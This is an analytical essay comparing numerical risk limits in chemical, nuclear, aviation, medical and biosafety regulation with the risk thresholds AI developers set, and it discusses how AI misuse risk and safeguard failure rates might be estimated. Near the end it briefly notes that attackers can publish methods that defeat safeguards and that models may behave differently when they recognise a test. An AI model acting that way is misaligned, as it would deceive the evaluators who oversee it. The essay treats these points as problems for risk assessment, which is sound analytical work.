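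HSE considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations next to people's homes. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE can therefore point to elected politicians who accepted a known risk on behalf of the public, which no AI developer can do for its own limits.

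California's AI law uses almost the same number of casualties as HSE's criterion, but its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries specifies no frequency. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year that its model will contribute to an incident with 60 deaths. At a chemical site, that risk would be ten times the level HSE's criterion treats as tolerable. California's law would let the developer continue as long as the developer followed its own framework. HSE warns that its figure may not be valid for very different kinds of hazard, so California could not simply have copied it. But since the legislature could agree on a casualty threshold, it could at least ask a regulator to propose a frequency.

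HSE's criteria are guidelines, which it says people should interpret "with commonsense". Operators' binding duty is to take reasonably practicable measures, and HSE can serve notices on them or prosecute them if they don't. Some high-risk activities also need its consent. When an individual's risk is above the limit, HSE's inspectors have expected the operator to reduce it almost whatever the cost. The 50-death criterion had less force. In guidance for chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely "societal" risk, where many people might die but no individual's risk is especially high. It encouraged operators to take cheap measures voluntarily.

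Operators can also misuse the numbers. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a 2018 paper by four consultants (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues), criticised the way companies turn HSE's document into targets. One easy mistake is to check each hazard separately against a limit on the total, as with the two hazards in the opening example. HSE is republishing the framework on its website and does not intend to change its principles.

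Nuclear operators in Britain face stronger penalties, but again for breaking rules and not for exceeding a number. A company that breaches any of the 36 conditions in its site licence can receive an unlimited fine. ONR policy does apply one number directly, keeping a company responsible for a nuclear site until the most exposed person's yearly risk of death from the remaining radioactivity is below 1 in a million.

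### How steeply should the limit fall?

A single criterion for 50 deaths does not say what to do about accidents that kill 10 people or 1,000. Regulators fill the gap with a sloping line on an F/N diagram, also called a societal-risk curve. If F is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, the limit usually has the form

F = C / Nᵃ

where C sets how strict the limit is overall and the exponent *a* sets how much rarer large accidents have to be. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −*a*.

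HSE extended its criterion with an exponent of 1. The criterion allows a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year for 50 deaths, so C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. Accidents with at least 10 deaths may then happen at most once in 1,000 years, and those with at least 1,000 deaths at most once in 100,000 years. The second operator in the opening example was exactly on this line, with a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths.

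The Netherlands has traditionally used an exponent of 2 for hazardous installations, with C = 0.001 and N starting at 10. Accidents with at least 10 deaths may happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and those with at least 100 deaths no more than once in 10 million years. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's.

With an exponent of 1, a site exactly on the line has the same expected number of deaths from accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people as from accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000. With an exponent of 2, the limit allows the larger accidents only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. An exponent above 1 therefore treats large accidents as worse than their death tolls alone would imply. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a milder weighting, with an exponent of 1.2 for early deaths, so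 that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. The NRC's final objectives limit the risk to individuals and contain no such weighting.

Suppose a plant being checked against the Dutch criterion could have three accidents: a leak that kills 10 people, a fire that kills 20 and an explosion that kills 40. All frequencies in the table are per 10 million years.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Its own frequency | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Dutch limit | HSE's line |
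|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 10 | 50 | 78 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Fire | 20 | 22 | 28 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Explosion | 40 | 6 | 6 | 6.25 | 2,500 |

Each accident would be within the limit by itself. But F counts every accident with at least N deaths, so the figure for 20 deaths includes both the fire and the explosion, and their total of 22 + 6 = 28 exceeds the limit of 25. The operator would have to make the fire or the explosion less likely. Under HSE's line, the same plant would pass with frequencies less than a hundredth of the limit.

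The Dutch curve was only a reference value, and local authorities could approve a plant above it if they justified the decision. But the limit on an individual's risk was binding, at 1 in a million a year for people in nearby homes.

The choice of exponent would matter more for AI than for a chemical plant, because the possible death tolls cover a much wider range. Two regulators might both allow a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 for an attack that kills 50 people. For an attack that kills 5 million, the regulator using an exponent of 1 would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 500 million, and the one using an exponent of 2 would allow 1 in 50 trillion.

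### Targets for individual safeguards

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four reliability targets called safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, each level covers a tenfold range. At level 1, the equipment may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and at level 4 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The automatic shutdown in the earlier reactor example, which could fail once in 1,000 times, is on the border between levels 2 and 3. For equipment that works continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

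Higher levels require more independent checking of the work, normally by a separate organisation at the top level. For software, the standard requires stricter development and testing methods at each higher level rather than the calculated failure rate it requires for hardware, because programs don't wear out and their faults come from design mistakes. A developer that applied these levels to an AI model's refusals would have to decide whether to treat the refusals as a component with a failure rate or as software.

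### Where the numbers misled

NASA managers' estimate of the space shuttle's risk is a well-known example of a reassuring number with little evidence to support it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger and its seven crew, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

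The Space Shuttle program lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about 1 in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and nearly 40% if the engineers' estimate had been right.

Evidence for the higher estimate was available before the accident. A safety officer had found that earlier solid-fuel rockets failed about once in 25 flights, and thought that great care might reduce this to 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets were uncrewed, whereas a vehicle with people on board must have a probability of success very close to 1. They seem to have inferred how safe the shuttle was from how safe it needed to be. NASA also built the shuttle, estimated its risk and decided when to fly it, much as AI developers do with their models.

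A limit can also fail because somebody puts a hazard in the wrong severity class. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. If it had classified the failure as catastrophic, the allowed probability would have been 10,000 times lower, and Boeing could not have let a single faulty sensor cause it. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, which the 2024 guidance does.

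The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, compared risk estimates for nuclear plants of the same design. Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee share a Westinghouse design and an owner. The owner first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice as likely. Similar plants can have different risks, but a change this large could move a plant across a limit because analysts revised their method. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors has been much less reliable in practice than estimated in the risk assessments.

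The NRC's advisory committee had acknowledged this kind of weakness in 1987, citing a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". It asked the NRC to leave margins in its rules for errors in the estimates. It still recommended keeping the goals because it thought they would help regulators and companies make more consistent decisions.

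## Regimes that judge risk without one fixed number

A British employer can break safety law without exceeding any of HSE's numerical limits, because employers must also keep each risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

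### What gross disproportion requires

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safeguard is worth adopting if its benefits exceed its costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that under ALARP, an employer must adopt a safeguard even if its costs exceed its benefits, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million and prevents 0.5 expected deaths. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000. The benefit is 0.5 × £2,264,000, or £1,132,000, so the safeguard costs about 1.8 times its benefit and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if the employer treats costs of up to twice the benefit as proportionate, the limit is £2,264,000, so it has to install the safeguard at £2 million but could refuse at £2.5 million.

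HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) describes the value of a prevented death as the value of a small change in the risk of death. This value is not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

The factor of two is only illustrative, since HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. Its rule of thumb, which dates from the Sizewell B inquiry, is a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Factors vary more widely in practice. In a comparison prepared for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the engineering firm Arup found an energy company that uses factors from 1 to 100. People applying ALARP can therefore disagree even when they agree on the costs and the expected deaths.

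Most employers never do this calculation. If HSE recognises an established good practice, it expects employers to follow it or show that their alternative works at least as well. They cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify a lower standard. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) found that only about half of the companies consulted could give an example of using quantitative analysis to test for gross disproportion. ORR does not routinely check companies' decisions about what is reasonably practicable, but it can take enforcement action when they break the law.

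The method can support or rule out a safety measure. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports that after a collision at Salisbury, Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's tracks, decided that refitting some train protection equipment was not reasonably practicable. Network Rail used the same method to justify better control of trackside vegetation after two other accidents.

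An AI developer could apply the test without setting a maximum risk. Suppose a £50 million safeguard would halve the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent 5 expected deaths a year, worth about £11.3 million. If the safeguard lasts one year, it costs 4.4 times its benefit, so the developer could refuse it with a factor of 3 but not with a factor of 10. ORR thinks a larger factor is right when many people could die in a single event. The developer would still need to estimate how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

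HSE also allows a company to relax a standard it set for itself if it still meets the standard HSE recognises. Anthropic relaxed its own standard when it dropped its promise to pause, but no regulator had set a minimum it still had to meet.

### At least as safe as what came before

French law requires a new metro, tram or similar system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as systems that provide comparable services. The requirement is in Article 3 of the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), as quoted by STRMTG, the state's technical service for this kind of transport. The principle is known as GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) applies a similar rule to local passenger railways.

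The comparison is between overall levels of safety, so a driverless metro could presumably carry a slightly higher risk of one kind of accident if it reduced the risk of another kind by more. British law is stricter on this point, because a company may not offset one risk against another and must control each as far as is reasonably practicable.

GAME requires a reference system with a known and accepted safety record. The comparison must also account for improvements in engineering practice since that system was built, so the standard should rise over time. The marginal-risk clauses in AI frameworks also compare a new model with what is already available, but when the baseline is a competitor's model, nobody has first established that this baseline is safe enough. A new tram usually replaces an old one or does a similar job, while a new AI model often adds abilities that no earlier system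 had.

France has faced this problem with self-driving shuttles. The STRMTG's *Technical Guide for "GAME" demonstration for ARTS* covers automated road transport with innovative functions, which may have no complete technical standard and no acceptable reference system. In that case, the applicant has to do a detailed risk analysis. British rail rules similarly let a company justify a significant change by following a code of practice, comparing it with a similar system or estimating the risk explicitly. Comparison can spare engineers from estimating risk, but a suitable system to compare against is least likely to exist when the technology is new.

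German engineers developed a different comparison, called minimum endogenous mortality. They started from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, which they took to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system should not noticeably increase that rate. The 1999 version of the European railway standard EN 50126 interprets this as a twentieth of it:

2/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

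The system may add a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 100,000 for any individual. This limit is a twentieth of the death rate among children, so it would halve if that rate halved. Because the baseline comes from death statistics, no earlier railway is needed for comparison. The choice of a twentieth is still a judgment, based on the idea that a person is exposed to many technical systems at once.

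The rule would work badly for a technology that affects everyone. If an AI system exposed all 8 billion people to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000 a year. The railway standard tightens the limit for accidents that could kill more than about 100 people, but it was written for train crashes.

### Medical devices: the manufacturer sets the criterion

Like AI developers, manufacturers of medical devices decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for these devices, does not set a level but requires a company's top management to establish a policy for choosing acceptance criteria. The company then writes the criteria for each device into a risk management plan before it evaluates that device's risks.

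The manufacturer of a pump that delivers painkillers into a patient's vein might decide in its plan that a fatal overdose may happen at most once in 10 million uses. If its engineers estimate one in a million, they have to reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, for instance by adding a valve that limits the flow. An alarm is the next best option, and a warning in the manual comes last. If the risk is still too high and nothing more is practicable, the company may try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. Otherwise it has to change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device. After dealing with the individual risks, the company also evaluates the overall residual risk.

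The 2019 edition also requires criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate, as is often the case with software. The original version of IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, required manufacturers to assume that any software failure that could contribute to a hazard would happen. The severity of the possible harm and the protection outside the software then determined how strict the development process had to be. An AI developer that believes it cannot estimate the probability of misuse could similarly assume that attackers will get past the model's refusals, and decide in advance what the remaining safeguards must achieve.

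A manufacturer could choose a lenient criterion, so outside checks matter. For all but the lowest-risk devices, EU law generally requires a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess manufacturers. Its auditors examine the company's quality system and technical documents, including its risk management. The law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so meeting their own criterion is not enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve most of the highest-risk devices before sale. Many medium-risk devices need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which is another comparative rule. After release, manufacturers in both places must report serious incidents, and regulators can force a device off the market.

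These checks can fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, and the scandal helped bring about stricter EU rules in 2017. Manufacturers also choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

AI developers that follow the EU Code of Practice do roughly what ISO 14971 requires of medical device makers. However, the maker of a medical pump has to convince an outside body before selling it, while an AI model can go on sale without outside certification. The Commission can intervene if it disagrees with the developer's assessment.

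### Medicines: the regulator weighs each drug

The FDA has no maximum death rate for a new medicine. It approves a drug if the company has shown that it works and if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. The FDA's reviewers set out their reasoning under four headings: how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, the drug's benefits, and its risks, including how doctors could manage them. For each, they record the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions.

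Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug sold as Tysabri, shows why a single risk limit for all drugs would be awkward. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and the manufacturers suspended sales three months later because some patients had developed a rare brain infection that is often fatal or severely disabling. Three of roughly 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials got the infection, or about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months. But the drug had also cut relapses by about two-thirds. In June 2006, the FDA let it return under a programme that registered every patient and restricted who could prescribe it, though it would not have accepted the same risk from a headache pill.

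The FDA itself decides whether to approve a drug. It often consults a committee of outside experts but can overrule them, as it did in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. In the EU, a committee of the European Medicines Agency recommends whether to approve a drug, and the European Commission formally decides.

Drug regulators do not fix the acceptable balance of benefit and risk in advance, but before a major trial produces results, they expect the company to specify which outcome it will measure, how it will analyse the data and what will count as success. If the drug then fails to reduce heart attacks, the company can't easily switch to another outcome on which the drug happened to do well. AI developers could likewise specify the measures, analysis and success criteria for their safeguard tests in advance,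 even if they left the final decision to judgment.

Drug review is a weaker precedent for weighing the benefits of AI. A patient who takes natalizumab bears most of the risk, receives the benefit and can refuse the drug. Most people killed in an AI-enabled biological attack would not have agreed to the risk, and some would never have used the model. Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test" also has no counterpart to the FDA, which gains nothing from a drug's sales.

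### Biosafety levels: the organism determines the controls

Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, each with its own list of precautions. In the United States, researchers can work with harmless strains of *E. coli* at level 1, on an open bench. Level 2 covers microbes such as salmonella. Work with the bacterium that causes tuberculosis generally requires level 3, where labs have two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inwards. Ebola requires level 4, where staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves attached to closed cabinets.

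A laboratory chooses a starting biosafety level based on the organism, then adjusts it for the planned work. Growing large quantities of a microbe or creating a spray can call for stronger precautions than testing a patient's sample. An institution's biosafety committee reviews many of these decisions. The main American biosafety manual is advisory, but researchers can lose federal funding if they break related rules on genetic engineering. Government inspectors also check laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

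Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels in 2023. That system is attractive because a lab can choose precautions, such as a second door, without calculating the chance of an outbreak. But microbiologists assign most organisms to a level from long experience with how they spread and whom they harm. A new frontier model is more like an unknown organism, and its developer has to work out the right level while people are waiting to use it. Anthropic has since replaced most of its lists of controls with a requirement for strong arguments.

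A biosafety level also gives no estimate of how often an organism will escape, and it protects people only if the organism stays inside the laboratory. In 2014, staff in a high-containment laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories, wrongly believing they had killed the bacteria. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Anthropic's missing filters on contractor platforms were a similar failure, because its controls did not cover everyone who could use the models.

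### What stands in for the number

| Regime | What quantity? | What level? | Fixed beforehand? | Who judges? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | A safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents | Up to gross disproportion | The duty, yes. The factor, often not | The employer, then inspectors and courts | Install the safeguard or risk prosecution |
| French GAME rule | Overall safety | At least that of the reference system | Yes, once there is a reference | The state, from the applicant's evidence | Improve the system before it opens |
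| German mortality rule | One person's yearly risk of death | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | Engineers, then the approving authority | Redesign |
| ISO 14971 | Probability and severity of harm | The manufacturer chooses | Yes | The manufacturer, then usually an outside body | Redesign, justify by benefits, or abandon |
| Drug review | Benefits and harms to patients | Benefits must outweigh risks | The trial's measure of success, yes. The balance, no | The regulator | No sale, or sale with restrictions |
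| Biosafety levels | The organism and the planned work | Four sets of controls | Yes, for known organisms | The institution, with inspectors for some pathogens | No work without the controls |

Drug regulators come closest to the "holistic judgment" that OpenAI describes, and they show that a regime can be strict without a numerical limit. They can leave the acceptable balance of benefit and risk open because the regulator, not the company, makes the final decision. AI developers use similarly open-ended judgment but make the final decision themselves, and outside reviewers such as METR cannot stop a release.

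The legal duties on AI developers are also weaker than ALARP. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to prove that each safeguard it left out would have cost grossly more than it was worth. Such a duty would suit companies that cannot say how likely a catastrophe is, because they would at least have to explain why they had not done more.

AI frameworks often judge risk by comparison with a baseline, but their baselines lack the accepted safety record that the French rule depends on. In place of a fixed number, developers have most often used prescribed controls, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and Google DeepMind's recommended security levels. The companies wrote or selected these controls themselves and can revise them, whereas a university that wants to study Ebola can't decide for itself that biosafety level 3 is enough.

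## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to compare with a limit

A numerical limit is useful only if somebody can estimate a model's risk well enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. To estimate misuse risk, analysts usually multiply several factors, so moderate uncertainty about each factor becomes large uncertainty about the result.

### From a scenario to a number

An analyst starts with a scenario that specifies who attacks, what they attack and how. Four quantities then determine how much risk the model adds:

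- the number of attempts a year
- the chance that the model's safeguards fail, so that an attacker gets its help
- the increase in the attacker's chance of success with that help
- the number of deaths if the attack succeeds

Easier attacks may also attract more people, which would raise the number of attempts. The added risk is

expected deaths a year = attempts × chance that safeguards fail × added chance of success × deaths per success

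Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Experts think the model adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to the chance of success, and that the safeguards fail between 1% and 10% of the time. The lowest estimate is 10 × 1% × 0.1% × 1,000, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. The highest is 10 × 10% × 1% × 1,000, or 10. If the limit is 1 expected death a year, the risk could be anywhere from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit.

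Whoever sets the limit also has to decide which figure in this range to compare with it. Suppose the two uncertain factors are independent and the probability for each is spread evenly across its range on a logarithmic scale. The median is then exactly 1, so the model just passes. The mean is about 1.5, so the model fails, because the high values raise the mean more than the low values reduce it. A cautious regulator might use the figure that the risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding, which is nearly 5. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide this kind of uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

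A rough estimate is good enough when the limit is far from the estimate. The model in this example would pass a limit of 100 expected deaths even on the worst assumptions and fail a limit of 0.01 even on the best.

### Working backwards from the limit

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the twelve frameworks, recommends pairs of capability and safeguard thresholds in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Doing the calculation in reverse gives these pairs.

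In the example, the model stays within the limit of 1 as long as the added chance of success times the chance of safeguard failure is no more than 1 in 10,000. That gives the following pairs:

| Added chance of success, at most | Safeguards may fail, at most | Tests without a failure needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | About 30 |
| 1% | 1% | About 300 |
| 10% | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

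Staff can now check a model against a row of the table instead of estimating deaths before every release. But the thresholds still depend on how many people try to cause harm, as in the pathogen example.

According to SaferAI, many arguments about capability thresholds are disagreements about how much risk to tolerate, which is left unstated. Typically, one person says a model is too dangerous because an attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of this at about 5% and considers that acceptable, arguing that it would be hard to get the chance much lower and that doing nothing is at least as risky.

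A few developers have set numerical thresholds for one factor in the chain. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. In 2023, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped the figure for unknown reasons. Cost and productivity are easier to measure than harm, but someone would still have to estimate how many more attacks people would launch if attacks cost a tenth as much.

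### How many tests a rare failure needs

The last column of the table comes from the 3/*n* rule used earlier for misbehaviour in tests. If safeguards fail in a fraction *p* of attempts and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The boundary is where

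(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that safeguards fail less than 1% of the time, testers therefore need about 300 attempts without a failure. If the safeguards fail once, they need about 470 attempts in total to support the same claim.

Showing that aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour is met would require about 3 billion hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would take a thousand years to log those hours.

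Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for flight software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. They extrapolated from an experiment in which a program became more reliable as researchers removed its bugs, and found that the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

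*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time the program could then run before failing. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults, for which the FAA relies partly on development assurance. The main aviation software standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". According to *Design for Validation*, British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, even though one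 of their senior officials admitted that they could not fully verify that software. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers put numbers on every other risk, but they concluded that nobody could demonstrate such high reliability in complex software.

So aviation is a poor precedent for proving that complex software almost never fails, but AI developers may not need that proof for misuse safeguards. The pairs in the table require tens to thousands of tests, and developers already run that many.

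The risk from misalignment is harder to estimate, because one bad session among a great many could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model runs 100 million sessions a year, and its developer wants the yearly chance of a catastrophe from these sessions to be at most 1 in 100. The chance per session must then be at most 1 in 10 billion, and showing this would take 30 billion test sessions without a failure. OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks for Astra could at best have shown a failure rate below 1 in 18,000.

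A developer could try to reach such low rates by combining safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 in 100 attacks and fail independently, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence, even for programs written by separate teams, because tests cannot confirm it at such low failure rates. Two AI filters trained on similar examples might well miss the same disguised requests, in which case the second would add almost no protection.

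### "Beware the analogy"

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit brought together people from nuclear power, aviation, AI companies and the EU's AI Office to discuss thresholds. According to OECD.AI's account, participants saw several obstacles to copying the older industries' limits: frontier AI systems are new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and people can use the systems for almost anything. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

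Early estimates of nuclear reactor risk met a similar objection. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that American regulators published the first systematic estimate of reactor accident risk in 1975, although one adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the numbers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected them in 1979. Although the probabilities were doubtful, the analysts had learned that apparently minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such events later that year.

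Reactor analysts could also break an accident down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, and observe many of those failures separately. AI analysts lack this advantage because much of an AI misuse scenario depends on people who are trying to defeat the safeguards.

Attackers look for cases that testers missed, and once one attacker finds a way past a filter, others can copy it. Suppose the safeguards in the worked example fail 1% of the time and the model adds one percentage point to the chance of success, which gives 1 expected death a year. If someone publishes a method that always works, the failure rate rises to 100% and expected deaths rise to 100 a year. Even a 5% yearly chance of this would add about 5 expected deaths, five times the original estimate, so testers who measure only the average failure rate would miss most of the risk.

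Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that experts raised at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Repeating the test does not correct for this, because each repetition can mislead in the same way.

An aircraft's design also stays largely fixed after certification. AI developers, by contrast, replace models every few months, and users connect them to new tools that the original tests did not cover, so a risk estimate can be out of date by the time it is finished.

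Finally, analysts have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Insurers can compare a flood risk model with past floods, but AI risk analysts are trying to prevent the events that would test their estimates. In the worked example, the highest estimate implies a 1 in 100 chance of an attack each year. Ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an attack.

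Cybersecurity has decades of data on breaches and software flaws. Biology has no comparable database of attacks, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expects estimates of biological risk to rely more on experts' reasoning about attacks that have never happened. But the cyber data may become less useful as more attackers use AI, because analysts need to know how well attackers do without AI to measure how much it helps them.

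### Asking experts what a test score means

Researchers have begun to build quantitative models, mostly for cyberattacks. They use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists, to connect test scores with harm.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a criminal group succeeds at one step of an attack, creating and deploying malware inside a large company it has already tricked its way into. The researchers gave experts a baseline estimate of 25% for the group's chance of success without AI. They also showed the experts five hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success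 if its AI model could solve that challenge but nothing harder.

The experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They worked in two groups that disagreed. For the second-hardest challenge, three people in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. One group thought that a capable model would help criminals a lot because many of them lack technical skill, while the other thought that self-contained puzzles are a poor guide to the messy work of making working malware.

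Only seven experts answered throughout, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. Experts had just 15 minutes per challenge, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the challenges got harder. The disagreement is still informative. It was about what measurements of AI models meant, so more measurements would not resolve it. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly compare how well people do with and without AI.

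### SaferAI's nine models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole attacks. It models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the economic damage per success. The chance of success is a product of probabilities for the steps of the attack, such as getting into a network or gaining greater control over it.

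No formula exists to convert a test score directly into each of these quantities, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's general approach, has experts estimate every quantity at five levels of capability. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers as a group, and estimate again. A computer then draws thousands of random values from their ranges and multiplies them, which produces a distribution of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

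Estimating risk this way takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. SaferAI estimates that the process costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wide ranges when their answers were far from the group's, but others showed almost no such pattern. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

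For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when factors are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70% too low, the result is 97% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also notes that using AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are is circular, which becomes more worrying as models get better at recognising evaluations.

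In the nine models, the AI of late 2025 appears to have increased the risk in seven scenarios and reduced it in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowered the average. At least part of the reduction therefore seems to come from the method.

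The models leave out safeguards, which is a more basic problem for comparing their results with a limit. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time. The results therefore describe the risk before safeguards, while a release decision depends on the risk that remains afterwards. In the worked example, leaving out safeguards that fail 1% of the time would make the risk look 100 times larger. The models also hold defences constant, although defenders can use AI too.

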